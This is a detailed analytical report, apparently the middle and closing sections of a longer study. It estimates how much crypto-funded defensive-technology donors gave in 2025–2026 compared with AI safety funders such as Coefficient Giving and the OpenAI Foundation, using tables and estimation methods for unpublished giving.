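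### Gitcoin and the Ethereum Foundation

Gitcoin distributes money through quadratic funding, a method that Buterin, the economist Glen Weyl and Zoë Hitzig, then a PhD student at Harvard, proposed in a 2019 paper. It uses donations from many people to decide how to divide a larger pool of money. If the people who support a project give amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project's total should be

*T* = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

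The pool pays the difference between the total, *T*, and what people gave. If 100 people give $1 each, *T* is $10,000, so the pool adds $9,900. If one person gives $100, *T* is $100 and the pool adds nothing. The method favors projects with many donors over those with a few large donations. In practice the pool is never big enough to pay every match in full, so Gitcoin reduces the matches to fit.

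By August 2022, quadratic funding had directed over $20 million to open-source software, mainly through Gitcoin, according to the encyclopedia article *Vitalik Buterin*. Gitcoin's grants programme started in 2019, so this averages about $6 million a year. Most of the funded projects built general tools for Ethereum. A narrow count of d/acc funding would include only projects that protect users, such as privacy and security software, and would come to much less than $6 million a year.

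Gitcoin's totals include both the public's donations and the matching pool, so any money that Buterin or the Ethereum Foundation pays into the pool has to be subtracted from their own rows to avoid counting it twice.

The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the development of Ethereum, spent about $135 million in 2023, mostly on Ethereum itself. Its research on zero-knowledge proofs could qualify as d/acc under a broad product test. If a quarter of the foundation's spending qualified, that would be about $34 million, more than all of Buterin's confirmed personal giving. But the foundation's purpose is to maintain a blockchain, and if that counted as defence, almost any security-conscious software company would count too.

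The foundation is also cutting its spending. Buterin called his January withdrawal his "own share of the austerity", which suggests that some of his grants will fund work the foundation might otherwise have paid for. If so, part of his $7–12 million a year is not additional money, and d/acc funding may be growing less than it seems.

### How token prices change a yearly total

The dollar value of a gift of tokens depends on the price used to convert it, and that price can change within a day. On 26 February 2026, ether traded between $1,816 and $2,100, so Buterin's 16,384 ETH was worth between $29.8 million and $34.4 million. An estimate using the day's lowest price would be about 13 per cent smaller than one using the highest.

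Three rules avoid most of the problems in valuing these gifts. Tokens sent straight to a recipient, as with Session and SimpleX, are best valued at the price on the day of the transfer. Tokens that the donor sells first are best valued at the dollars from the sale. For money that an endowment already holds in shares, the token price no longer matters, and the figure to use is what the endowment pays out. Applying more than one rule to the same money would count it twice. The Shiba Inu gift to FLI can be counted as $665 million in 2021 or $26.7 million in 2025, but a total that covers both years can't include both figures.

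Crypto-derived money also depends less on token prices than one might expect. By the end of 2022, Lightcone's assets moved with share prices, and FLI held only about $31,000 in digital assets at the end of 2024. Buterin's set-aside was the 2026 amount most exposed to ether, and he fixed its dollar value by selling in February.

Cryptocurrency prices matter more for when donors give. In 2021, when prices were high, FLI received the $665 million and an anonymous crypto donor gave $15.6 million to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nothing of that size has followed. A multi-year average that includes 2021 would make crypto donors look like the largest funders in the field, while one that starts in 2023 would make them look minor.

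The table brings together the estimates for 2025 and 2026. "Guess" means that no public evidence supports a narrower range. The Gitcoin row uses the early average as its maximum.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | Status | Crypto fortune | d/acc reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI grants | $26.7 million | $26.7 million | Published for 2025, carried forward for 2026 | Yes | No |
| Balvi and Kanro | $0–40 million | $0–40 million | Guess | Yes | Yes |
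| Buterin directly | $0.8 million | $7–12 million | Confirmed minimum for 2025, estimate for 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Tallinn, AI safety | $34.3 million | $44 million | Published for 2025, partly expected for 2026 | Partly | Mostly no |
| McCaleb, AI safety | none found | none found | No published grants | Yes | No |
| Gitcoin, defensive share | $0–6 million | $0–6 million | Guess | Mostly | Partly |

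On the wealth test, the totals including Tallinn are $62–108 million for 2025 and $78–129 million for 2026. Without him, they are $28–74 million and $34–85 million. Counting only donors who give for d/acc reasons, they are $1–47 million and $7–58 million. Balvi and Kanro account for most of the width of every range, so reading their wallets year by year would improve the estimate more than anything else.

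## What defensive-technology funders outside cryptocurrency give

Donors who give for d/acc reasons probably gave between $7 million and $58 million in 2026. Companies, governments and one very rich foundation announced far more for similar kinds of protection, but most of it isn't philanthropy. About $65–190 million of this counts as philanthropy for 2026, and nearly all of that depends on the OpenAI Foundation, which hadn't published the grants by 1 November.

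### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme

The OpenAI Foundation's tax return values its stake in OpenAI at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, which makes the foundation the largest US charity by assets, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes the New York Times. The foundation gave only about $41 million in 2025. Manifund puts the foundation's AI safety grants for that year at zero, which is plausible because the programme the foundation launched in 2025, the People-First AI Fund, supports community non-profits.

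The AI resilience programme came later. Its head is Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, wrote in June 2026 that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants, and he named four areas of work:

- **Bio-resilience** covers protective equipment, indoor air cleaning, early detection of outbreaks and medical countermeasures, with priority for methods that work against any pathogen.
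- **Cyber-resilience** is mainly for organisations that can't afford to defend themselves.
- **AI model safety** includes independent bodies that evaluate AI systems, and research on keeping those systems under human control.
- **AI's impact on young people** begins with research on learning, development and human connection.

The first two would mostly pass the product test on its narrow reading, and model safety would pass only on the broad one. Research on young people is neither defence nor AI safety in the sense used here.

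The foundation hasn't said how it divides the money. If each area got a quarter, about half of the total would pass the narrow test and three-quarters the broad one. That would be $65 million or $98 million of the $130 million from June, and $125 million or $188 million of the $250 million that Manifund estimates for the whole of 2026. The equal split is a guess, and a single large grant could make it wrong.

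Manifund's $250 million estimate assumes, in effect, that the programme would approve almost as much in the second half of the year as in the first. That pace is possible, since the first $130 million took only "a few short months", but the programme's small staff is a reason for doubt. Manifund counts three people working on it, which would mean more than $80 million each, compared with about $13 million each at Coefficient Giving. A team that small can approve $250 million only by making a few very large grants.

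Outsiders can't check this because the recipients' names aren't public. At the start of October, the OpenAI Foundation's homepage still listed the June essay as the latest news on resilience. The foundation does publish names for other programmes. For example, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists all 163 non-profits that share $50 million from the second People-First AI Fund. Some secrecy would make sense for biological and cyber work, or the contracts may have taken longer than expected.

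Later totals don't settle the matter either. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax return, adds that the foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments in the eight months to December and paid out several hundred million dollars. Part of those commitments clearly went elsewhere. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets. Subtracting these and the $50 million for community groups leaves up to $725 million for resilience, a programme on jobs, and several smaller projects. The $250 million would fit within that remainder, but so would half or twice that amount.

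Zaremba also mentions $25 billion for resilience and life sciences "in the years ahead". He doesn't give an end date or say how much would go to each area, so none of it belongs in an annual figure yet. But it could quickly change the comparison. If the foundation spent the money over ten years and gave resilience only a tenth, the programme would get $250 million a year.

It isn't clear which group of donors the foundation belongs to. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI alignment researcher, joined its board in September 2026, and Michael Belinsky, who had led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, moved there in July. Its model safety grants may therefore go to many of the organisations that Coefficient already supports, but its money comes from neither crypto nor an effective-altruist donor. The best solution is to give it a separate row and show the ratio with and without it.

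### Smaller grants

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit with hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, is much closer to d/acc in spirit. In its 2026 call, it asked for work on local computing, coordination and accountability, and science that relies on AI. Everything it funds must be open source, as Balvi also requires. Awards are typically $30,000–100,000, though it will consider more for the right project.

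Foresight's total is not public, but it must be small, since twenty awards of this size would come to between $0.6 million and $2 million. The call closed on 31 October and decisions take about three months, so this round's grants count toward 2027.

Halcyon Futures helps start new organisations in AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. It makes seed grants of up to $3 million to non-profits, gives up to $500,000 to people changing careers, and invests in companies. Halcyon doesn't publish how much it gives each year. It reports only that it has helped launch 30 organisations and companies, which have raised $500 million in follow-on funding. Most of that money presumably came from others. Some of it may be Coefficient money that a list already includes, and some is surely ordinary investment. The total therefore can't be used to measure Halcyon's own giving, and Halcyon's row has to stay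 blank.

### Investments in companies

An investor may get the money back, so an investment isn't worth as much as a grant of the same size. The part that counts as a gift is

*E* = *I* − *R* / (1 + *r*)ᵗ

The gift in an investment is *I* − *R*/(1 + *r*)^*t*, where *I* is the amount invested, *R* is what the investor expects to get back after *t* years, and *r* is the yearly return available on a comparable investment. Suppose an investor puts $5 million into a company that makes air filters and expects to get back $5 million after seven years, when similar investments would have earned 8 per cent a year. That repayment is worth about $2.9 million today, so the gift is about $2.1 million, or 42 per cent of the investment. If the investor expected to earn the full 8 per cent, the gift would be zero.

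This rules out most venture capital, even when the product is clearly defensive. Red Queen Bio, for example, uses AI to design antibodies against dangerous pathogens. According to Under30CEO's *Startup Funding News*, OpenAI led the company's $15 million seed round in late 2025, Halcyon took part, and the company has now raised $36 million. That $36 million has no philanthropic value unless the investors accepted a lower return than they could get elsewhere. Halcyon may have done so, but its share of the round and its expected return are not public.

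Entrepreneurs First, which backs people before they have founded a company, raises the same problem. In October 2026 it and BlueDot Impact announced Fulcrum, a programme for AI safety entrepreneurs that opens with a seven-day remote challenge. BlueDot will consider those who finish for grants, and Entrepreneurs First will consider them for fellowships and investments. Neither has published amounts. BlueDot's grants would belong in BlueDot's own row, and the investments would need the discount. In November, all ten projects on BlueDot's list of ideas for founders were in biosecurity, so a funder known for AI safety courses also holds some defensive money.

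In October 2026, Coefficient Giving said that when it and Good Ventures invest in AI and biosecurity companies, by default they donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for mosquito nets. Coefficient also funds AI policy work and doesn't want a financial interest in companies those policies would affect.

Since Coefficient expects nothing back, *R* is zero for Coefficient and the whole investment counts as a gift. Two causes benefit from it, because the company gets the cash and the malaria charity gets shares that may one day be worth a lot or nothing. A list of Coefficient's giving across all causes could easily count the same $10 million twice, under biosecurity and global health. This comparison should count the cash under AI or biosecurity and leave out the shares.

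The Against Malaria Foundation says that Coefficient expects the investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. Companies that work on technical safety or security could fall within the categories that make up Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026, so adding the investments to that figure would risk counting them twice. Leaving them out until Coefficient lists them separately is the cautious choice.

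The same applies to Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for founders of new AI safety organisations. Some of these organisations will probably build defensive tools, but the money comes from Coefficient's own budget, so a separate row for Tailwind would count it twice.

### Computing power and credits

On 13 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves. Taken at face value, the pledge would make Nvidia one of the largest supporters of the field.

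The figure needs at least two adjustments. Spread over five years, the computing commitment comes to $50 million a year, and only about $10 million of that would fall in the last weeks of 2026 if it started at once. Counting the whole commitment in 2026 would suit a cash grant better than computing power, which gets cheaper every year and which the recipient can't save or spend on anything else.

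The other adjustment is from price to cost. Nvidia's valuation presumably reflects what a customer would pay, which is more than the computing costs Nvidia to provide. If that cost is between a third and a half of the stated value, the gift costs Nvidia $17–25 million a year. The fractions are assumptions, since Nvidia hasn't published the cost. The value to researchers could be higher or lower than either figure. A laboratory that was about to buy the computing time saves the full price, while one that would never have bought it benefits without saving money.

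In September 2026 OpenAI, the company rather than the foundation, committed $1 billion to help essential services in the US defend themselves against cyberattacks through AI tools, training and technical aid, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). Coefficient expects to commit the same amount to AI safety in all of 2026, so counting the pledge at face value would badly distort the comparison. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefence as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the pledge as subsidised access to OpenAI's own products. "Subsidised" suggests that customers may still pay part of the price, and some will presumably keep paying when the subsidy ends. The pledge may well prevent attacks, but none of it belongs in a philanthropic total because it is also a sales programme.

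The vocabulary of d/acc doesn't help to distinguish funding from product releases. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers vetted developers and US government partners access to a biology model, under a heading about "defensive acceleration". A keyword search for d/acc funding would find this announcement, although OpenAI files it under product releases.

Some companies separate cash from in-kind support. OpenAI promised 14 research projects on AI's social and economic effects $1 million in funding and up to $1 million in credits for its models between them, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026). Only the funding counts as cash here, and the credits go in a separate column. The cash share is harder to determine for the $5 million AI safety research fund from Mercor, a company with a platform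 of paid experts. The fund covers researchers' hours and conference costs as well as time with Mercor's own experts, and the mix depends on the project.

### Public money

Governments also pay for research that would pass the broad product test. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is a pooled fund of over £27 million (roughly $35 million) for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Nobody has published how much each backer gave.

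The fund is therefore partly public, partly philanthropic and partly corporate, in unknown proportions. Adding all of it would include taxpayers' money and might double-count money already in the rows for Schmidt and the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Leaving it out is the smaller error, because that omits at most some corporate gifts and Halcyon's share.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the government, joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, Google.org and the Cooperative AI Foundation in the $10 million funding call for research on safety when many AI systems interact. If the five contributed equally, ARIA's share would be $2 million, paid over one or two years.

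The US military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which funds university research on understanding AI systems, controlling them and making them robust. Awards in its second cycle are about $1.5 million each over one year. Universities had until 6 November to send abstracts, so most of that money will probably arrive in 2027. Even ten awards would total only about $15 million.

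These public amounts are small enough that including them would hardly change a comparison with Coefficient. The reason to exclude them is that a legislature or ministry decides on them, and taxpayers don't choose individual grants the way Buterin or Tuna does. An estimate of defensive research funding from all sources should include public money at full value, but that total wouldn't show how much one group of donors gives compared with another.

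### Where philanthropy stops

The product test alone can't set this boundary, because almost all security spending protects somebody. Industry estimates put worldwide cybersecurity spending at around $200 billion a year. One per cent of that is $2 billion, more than the $1.85 billion that Manifund expects from all its listed funders in 2026. If a coder counted a few large companies' security budgets, they would be far larger than the funding discussed so far, and the ratio between donors would depend mostly on which companies the coder chose.

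Vaccine funding is also hard to classify, though the sums are smaller. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation gave $40 million to a cancer centre in North Carolina for data that could improve personalised cancer vaccines, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026). That is more than everything the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2025. A loose definition of defence would include this grant, because it is philanthropy directed at a disease, and would also include the foundation's $100 million for life sciences. Buterin's account of biological defence covers diseases that spread between people, by accident or on purpose. Limiting the count to those diseases keeps air filters and outbreak detection and leaves out cancer and Alzheimer's.

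These cases suggest a workable boundary. Money counts if a private payer permanently gives up cash, mainly to protect people other than itself, and the direct product guards against attack, contagious disease or control by others. A bank's security budget doesn't count because the bank is protecting itself, and vaccine sales don't count because the buyer gets something in return. Nvidia's computing power doesn't count because it isn't cash, though it can appear beside the total at a discount. Some people would like a looser boundary because computing power matters a great deal to AI research, but that would let companies set the size of their own contribution by choosing a price.

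The table applies this boundary to 2026.

| Source | Announced | Add to the 2026 philanthropic total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | $130 million being finalised; Manifund estimates $250 million | $65–188 million, if the four areas get equal shares |
| Foresight Institute | $30,000–100,000 per award | Up to about $2 million, a guess |
| Halcyon Futures | No annual figure | Grants in full and the gift part of investments, both unknown |
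| Entrepreneurs First and Fulcrum | No amounts | Nothing yet |
| Coefficient's company investments | Hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027 | Nothing beyond Coefficient's own row |
| Project Tailwind | $200,000 to over $200 million per organisation | Nothing beyond Coefficient's own row |
| Nvidia | $250 million in computing over five years | Nothing; $17–25 million a year in a separate column |
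| OpenAI's cyberdefence pledge | $1 billion, mainly in access to its tools | Nothing |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million | Nothing |
| AI Forge | About $1.5 million per award | Nothing |

The same estimate for 2025 is close to zero because the OpenAI Foundation hadn't started its resilience grants. Counting only published grants would also put the foundation at zero for 2026. If the foundation publishes a list of its grants, that list should replace the whole first row, including the assumption of equal shares.

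## Estimating private and unpublished giving

Few funders publish every grant, and the OpenAI Foundation differs from the others mainly in how much it hasn't itemised. The unlisted share ranges from zero to about 90 per cent, depending on the funder. Grants missing from a funder's list are often still included in its total. Coefficient Giving's $351 million for 2025 presumably includes grants it never listed, so adding an allowance for them would count them twice. Only money missing from both the lists and the totals can change the comparison between d/acc and AI safety donors. In 2026 that money probably adds more dollars to the AI safety side, but it makes up most of what the d/acc side gives.

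### How gifts stay out of the lists

Public records don't link donors to the grants made from their donor-advised funds. The Lightcone Foundation, which holds part of Buterin's 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute, is a rare case where the payment into the fund is public. Its 2022 tax return, republished by Siviq, shows $10 million paid to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, where Lightcone set up a donor-advised fund. Kindora lists two later payments from Lightcone to the community foundation, of $8.5 million and $2.25 million, and another $10 million paid directly by the institute. Outsiders can't tell who ultimately received the $30.75 million, because the resulting grants are mixed with those of the community foundation's other clients.

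Some private donations may not have reached a recipient yet. US donor-advised funds held more than $326 billion in the 2024 financial year, and no law sets a deadline for spending it. In a typical year, more than a third of the accounts make no grants. Donors get their tax deduction when money enters an account, but an annual total should count it in the year it leaves.

Limited liability companies and foundations outside the United States generally don't file Form 990. Astralis, which has a British and a Swedish arm, names some grantees, such as the Singapore AI Safety Hub, but Manifund found no totals on Astralis's website. Giving through advisers is also hard to measure. Longview mostly recommends grants that its clients then make, and the only figure it publishes for a single fund is the number of organisations its Frontier AI Fund supported in nine months, which was 18. Lightcone Commons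 first listed its donors and their amounts, including two anonymous donors, but has since removed those two and most of the amounts from its website.

Some grants go unpublished because the recipient wants privacy. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) paid out $12.16 million between January 2022 and April 2023, and 52 of its 327 grantees asked for no public report, according to *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Those 52 received $1.41 million, an average of about $27,000 each, compared with $39,000 for the others. Open Philanthropy supplied about 45 per cent of the fund's money in 2022, so its own total already includes some of this unnamed giving.

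Political advocacy is probably the largest gap on the AI safety side. Public First Action, a non-profit that campaigns for AI safety and stronger oversight, is tied to three political action committees (PACs), which spend money on elections. It had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave $20 million of that. In April, Anthropic was the only donor the group had disclosed, and federal election law doesn't require it to report the others, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The remaining $60 million or so came from donors the public can't identify, except for any part raised by the PACs, which do name their donors.

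### Gaps that can be measured

For a few funders, a reliable total and a public list both exist, and the difference gives the hidden share.

| Funder and period | Total | On the public list | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI, 2025 | $351 million | $324.3 million | 8% |
| Coefficient Giving, AI, 2026 to mid-October | about $480 million | $240.6 million | 50% |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | $26.7 million | $7.08 million | 74% |
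| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, since 2023 | $47 million, an estimate | about $4 million | 91% |
| LTFF, 2017 to 2026 | $35.5 million | $30.6 million | 14% |
| LTFF, January 2022 to April 2023 | $12.16 million | $10.75 million | 12% |
| BlueDot Impact, rapid grants | $3.50 million | $2.09 million | 40% |

The 8 per cent gap for Coefficient is uncertain because the $351 million may include some of the GCR Opportunities Fund's grants and may leave out policy grants on the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list. The true gap could be zero or well above 8 per cent.

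The 50 per cent of 2026 money missing from the database consists of three grants: $160 million to Resolution, more than $70 million to Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Coefficient has announced all three, so they are missing because the database is updated late, not because they are secret. The Resolution grant was still missing more than three months after it was announced.

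The LTFF's hidden share also changes from year to year, so the share measured in one period is a poor guide to the next. For 2025, its public database and its payout chart both show $1,156,340 in 20 grants, so nothing is missing. For 2026, the database shows $0.69 million and the chart shows $1.52 million.

### The Future of Life Institute's other grants

The Future of Life Institute says its 2025 page highlights only "some" of its institutional grants. It made many others through calls for proposals, which have their own pages. The list is short for that reason, and it is unclear who received the other $19.6 million. The institute's audited accounts give only the total, and the tax returns on ProPublica end with 2024. With the usual extension, the 2025 return is due in mid-November 2026, and public copies will appear later.

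Kindora lists under 2025 a $25,025,000 grant to the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation. That would make the foundation the obvious candidate, but the grant dates from 2022. The foundation's own return for that year, summarised by Cause IQ, reports contributions of exactly that amount.

Judging by its 2025 accounts, the institute probably did not make a large new transfer to the foundation. US accounting rules require it to disclose material transactions with related organisations, and the section on these lists no grant to the foundation or any other sister body. The section does list the $45.2 million from Lightcone and some shared costs, for which the foundation owed the institute $959,308 and the institute owed the foundation $430,343.

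In 2024 the institute made $7.26 million in grants, and its return listed 12 of them, worth $6.3 million, according to the grant directory Grantable. If the 2025 return covers the same proportion, it will identify the recipients of about $23 million of the $26.7 million. Form 990 leaves out the names of foreign grantees and individuals, which probably explains much of the rest.

The recipient named in a tax return may pass the money on to others. One grant of $2.47 million to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, probably from 2024, supported the campaign group Encode, the journalism funder Tarbell, The Elders, the Collective Intelligence Project and university research on nuclear war. The return doesn't show how much went to each.

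### Scaling up from published grants

If *P* is the giving on a funder's list and *h* is its hidden share, its total giving is

*T* = *P* / (1 − *h*)

For the LTFF's 2022–23 grants, dividing $10.75 million by 0.884 gives the already known total of $12.16 million, so this is only a check. The formula is useful for estimating a funder's unknown total, using *h* from a funder whose total is known.

The estimate then depends almost entirely on which funder's hidden share is borrowed. Buterin's confirmed gifts for 2025 come to about $0.8 million. His total would be $0.9 million with the LTFF's hidden share of 12 per cent, $3 million with the Future of Life Institute's 74 per cent, and about $9 million with the Tactical Opportunities Fund's 91 per cent. Nothing in his record shows which funder he resembles. Balvi's known grants are less than a tenth of its money, which suggests a figure towards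 the top of that range, but Balvi may not have spent the rest.

Errors in *h* also matter much more when *h* is large. Raising *h* from 10 to 20 per cent increases the estimate by one-eighth, while raising it from 90 to 95 per cent doubles it. The method is reasonable for a funder that lists most of its grants but close to useless for one that lists only a few. If a funder lists no grants, the estimate is zero regardless of how much it gave.

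Dividing a published sum by the estimated share of giving that is public works only when the sum comes from a list of individual grants. Longview's $60 million for 2025 is already a total, although Longview itemises few of the grants behind it, so dividing it in this way would overstate Longview's giving.

### Tracing grants from the recipient's side

A researcher can estimate the most that unpublished donors could have given a US charity in one year by taking the total contributions on its tax return and subtracting small donations, government money, and every grant listed by its funders.

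Exact amounts sometimes identify a donor. The public copy of Lightcone's 2022 return replaces its contributors' names with "restricted" but gives their total as $162,587,667. The institute's return lists a grant to Lightcone of the same amount, so Lightcone had no other contributor that year. The institute's grant to the Future of Life Foundation likewise equals the foundation's total contributions of $25,025,000.

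This works less well for organisations with several funders. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to its announcement *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The announcement names five principal supporters, including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but doesn't give the amount each promised. The total helps check whether funders' lists add up to roughly the right amount, but it can't show which lists are incomplete.

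A donor and a recipient may also record the same gift in different years. The Future of Life Institute, like most US charities that follow standard accounting rules, records a contribution when it receives the money or an unconditional promise of it. A three-year grant without conditions can therefore appear entirely in the first year. A conditional pledge, such as Tallinn's matching offers, should appear only once the recipient has met the condition. What counts as a grant can also change. The institute reported $9.86 million in grants in its first statement for 2023 and $9.20 million in the later audited version, with almost the same total spending.

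The method's main weakness for a current estimate is delay. Returns for 2026 aren't due until May 2027, or November with an extension.

### Following wallets

Crypto donations, unlike others, leave a public record, usually within minutes of the transfer. A researcher who knows a donor's wallet, such as Balvi's, can use this record to list possible grants.

A list of a donor's outgoing transfers is only a list of possible grants because the ledger doesn't record why anyone sent the money. When people destroy coins, as Buterin did with most of his Shiba Inu in 2021, they usually send them to an address nobody can use, and the ledger records this as an ordinary transfer. A program that added up his outgoing transfers would have counted the destroyed coins as a $6 billion donation. Loans, investments and payments for services can also look like gifts.

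The receiving address may not help either. The trail may end at a payment firm, as with Balvi's gift to UC San Diego, or at the sale if the donor sells the coins before giving. Donors can also make gifts harder to trace by using a fresh wallet or privacy software, and d/acc supporters have more reason than most people to favor privacy software.

Tracing crypto wallets can bias the comparison, because nobody can trace gifts from a software fortune in the same way. A researcher who adds suspected wallet grants to the d/acc total should also search recipients' tax returns for unpublished effective-altruist grants.

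### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and fishing again. If the second catch is a fair sample, the share of it that carries marks should equal the share of all the fish that were marked the first time. Two lists of grants can stand in for the two catches:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

*N* is the estimated number of grants, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers on the two lists, and *m* is the number on both. Suppose one list has 400 grants, the other has 250, and 100 appear on both. Then *N* is 1,000. The two lists together contain 550 different grants, so about 450 are on neither.

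The estimate depends on the lists being independent. Suppose the second compiler adds 150 grants by copying them from the first list. The second list grows to 400 and the overlap to 250, so the estimate of *N* falls to 640, although the two lists together still contain the same grants. The usual margin of error also narrows, from about ±130 to about ±30, so the worse estimate looks more precise.

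Compilers of AI safety grant lists routinely copy from one another. Trace takes data from funders' pages and from the Donations List Website, so comparing Trace with either source would make the data seem nearly complete. The estimate could instead be too high if one list specialised in AI safety funders and the other in Ethereum projects. If they shared only 20 grants, the same lists of 400 and 250 would imply 5,000 grants in total.

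Comparing funders' lists with recipients' tax returns would be better, since different people compile them for different purposes. The method would still count grants rather than dollars, and *N* would be too low because large grants are more likely than small ones to appear in both places. It also can't detect grants that had no chance of appearing in either source, such as a transfer from a donor-advised fund abroad to a recipient that publishes nothing, though these are the grants a researcher most wants to find.

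### Anthropic's founders and staff

People who own Anthropic shares are the largest potential source of unpublished AI safety money. The company's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Each holds an estimated 1.8 per cent of the company, so at the $380 billion valuation of February 2026 their pledges were worth about $38 billion. At $850 billion, which speculative trading implied that spring, they would be worth about $85 billion. Other employees have pledged shares that may be worth billions more, and Anthropic has promised to match some of those gifts.

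The founders' pledges are not legally binding and don't commit the money to AI safety. Employees can't take back shares they have already moved into a donor-advised fund, but they can still wait years before recommending a grant.

Yearly giving to AI safety from pledged wealth can be estimated as the amount pledged, times the share paid out each year, times the share of that payout which goes to AI safety. If the founders paid out 1 per cent of the $38 billion a year and a tenth of it went to AI safety, AI safety would receive $38 million a year. With a 5 per cent payout and half of it for AI safety, it would receive $950 million, nearly as much as Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. There is no good evidence for either pair of assumptions.

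Little of this can have reached grantees in 2026, because Anthropic went public only recently and insiders usually can't sell their shares for about six months after a listing. Some staff were giving before the listing, and political filings are one of the few places their names appear. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reports that six people gave directly to the PACs connected to Public First Action, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there.

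Some of the other staff money may already be in the table of AI safety funders, because an employee who gives through Longview or Lightcone Commons adds to that platform's total without being publicly named. The best entry for Anthropic donors in 2026 is therefore "unknown", since any specific figure would be invented and could count some of the money twice.

### Which side gains more

The estimate of $7–58 million in d/acc funding for 2026 is already mostly an allowance for unpublished giving. Up to $52 million of it would come from Buterin, Balvi and Kanro, and almost none of that appears on a public grant list. Confirmed gifts in 2025 were $0.8 million, but Balvi and Kanro could have given up to $40 million more, which would make the total about 50 times as large.

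Hidden giving could not raise the AI safety total by anything like the same proportion. If all of Public First Action's $60 million from unnamed donors belongs to 2026, it would add 4 to 5 per cent to a total of $1.3–1.57 billion. But $60 million is slightly more than d/acc funding could gain even if Balvi and Kanro spent at the fastest rate in the range, and it leaves out whatever Anthropic's staff gave privately. Hidden giving therefore probably adds more dollars to AI safety than to d/acc in 2026, with odds of perhaps three in four. Those odds are a judgement, and they would be closer to even for someone who doesn't count political advocacy as AI safety funding or who thinks much of the $60 million arrived in 2025.

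For 2025 there is no good basis for choosing, because the known gap on the AI safety side is small and Balvi's spending is unknown.

One very large anonymous crypto gift could reverse the comparison for either year. Such a gift to a US charity is hard to hide for long, as the Future of Life Institute's $670.5 million in contributions for 2021 shows. Tax returns for years up to 2024 would probably have revealed another gift of that size by now, but returns for 2025 are only starting to appear.

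## Calculating the ratio under different definitions

In 2026, donors who give for d/acc reasons probably gave about 3 per cent of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety. Counting all donors with cryptocurrency fortunes raises that to about 8 per cent. Both figures rest on guesses about unpublished giving, but the choice of what to count affects the ratio more than most of those guesses do.

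### From a quick estimate to a better one

The quickest estimate starts with the ether that Vitalik Buterin set aside in January 2026, which is worth $7–15 million a year if spread over three to five years. That is about 1 per cent of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Adding Jaan Tallinn's $34.1 million through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the $26.7 million that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) granted in 2025 gives $68–76 million, or about 7 per cent.

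Most of these figures need correcting. Buterin sold his ether for less than its January value, so $12 million is a better upper end than $15 million. Reports also differ on what the money is for. Particle News' *Vitalik Buterin breaks with Future of Life Institute over AI lobbying* puts the allocation at about $40 million and ties it to defensive technology. *Vitalik Buterin Sells ETH to Fund Ecosystem Initiatives* (Miller, 2026) describes the sales as support for projects around Ethereum, especially privacy and open-source work. If much of the money goes to maintaining Ethereum, even $7 million a year is too high for d/acc.

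The quick estimate also leaves out Buterin's two biosecurity funds (Balvi and Kanro) and the $10 million that Tallinn gave through Lightcone Commons. But it treats all of Tallinn's money as crypto-derived and assumes that FLI will repeat its 2025 grants, though FLI gave only $7.3 million in 2024.

The table gives a low, middle and high value for each input in 2026.

| Input, 2026 | Low | Middle | High |
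|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin directly | $7 million | $9 million | $12 million |
| Balvi and Kanro | $0 | $20 million | $40 million |
| Gitcoin, defensive share | $0 | $3 million | $6 million |
| FLI grants | $7 million | $27 million | $27 million |
| Tallinn's crypto-derived giving | $0 | $22 million | $44 million |
| Coefficient, AI only | $790 million | $1,000 million | $1,165 million |
| Other large AI safety funders, net of repeats | $251 million | $412 million | $572 million |

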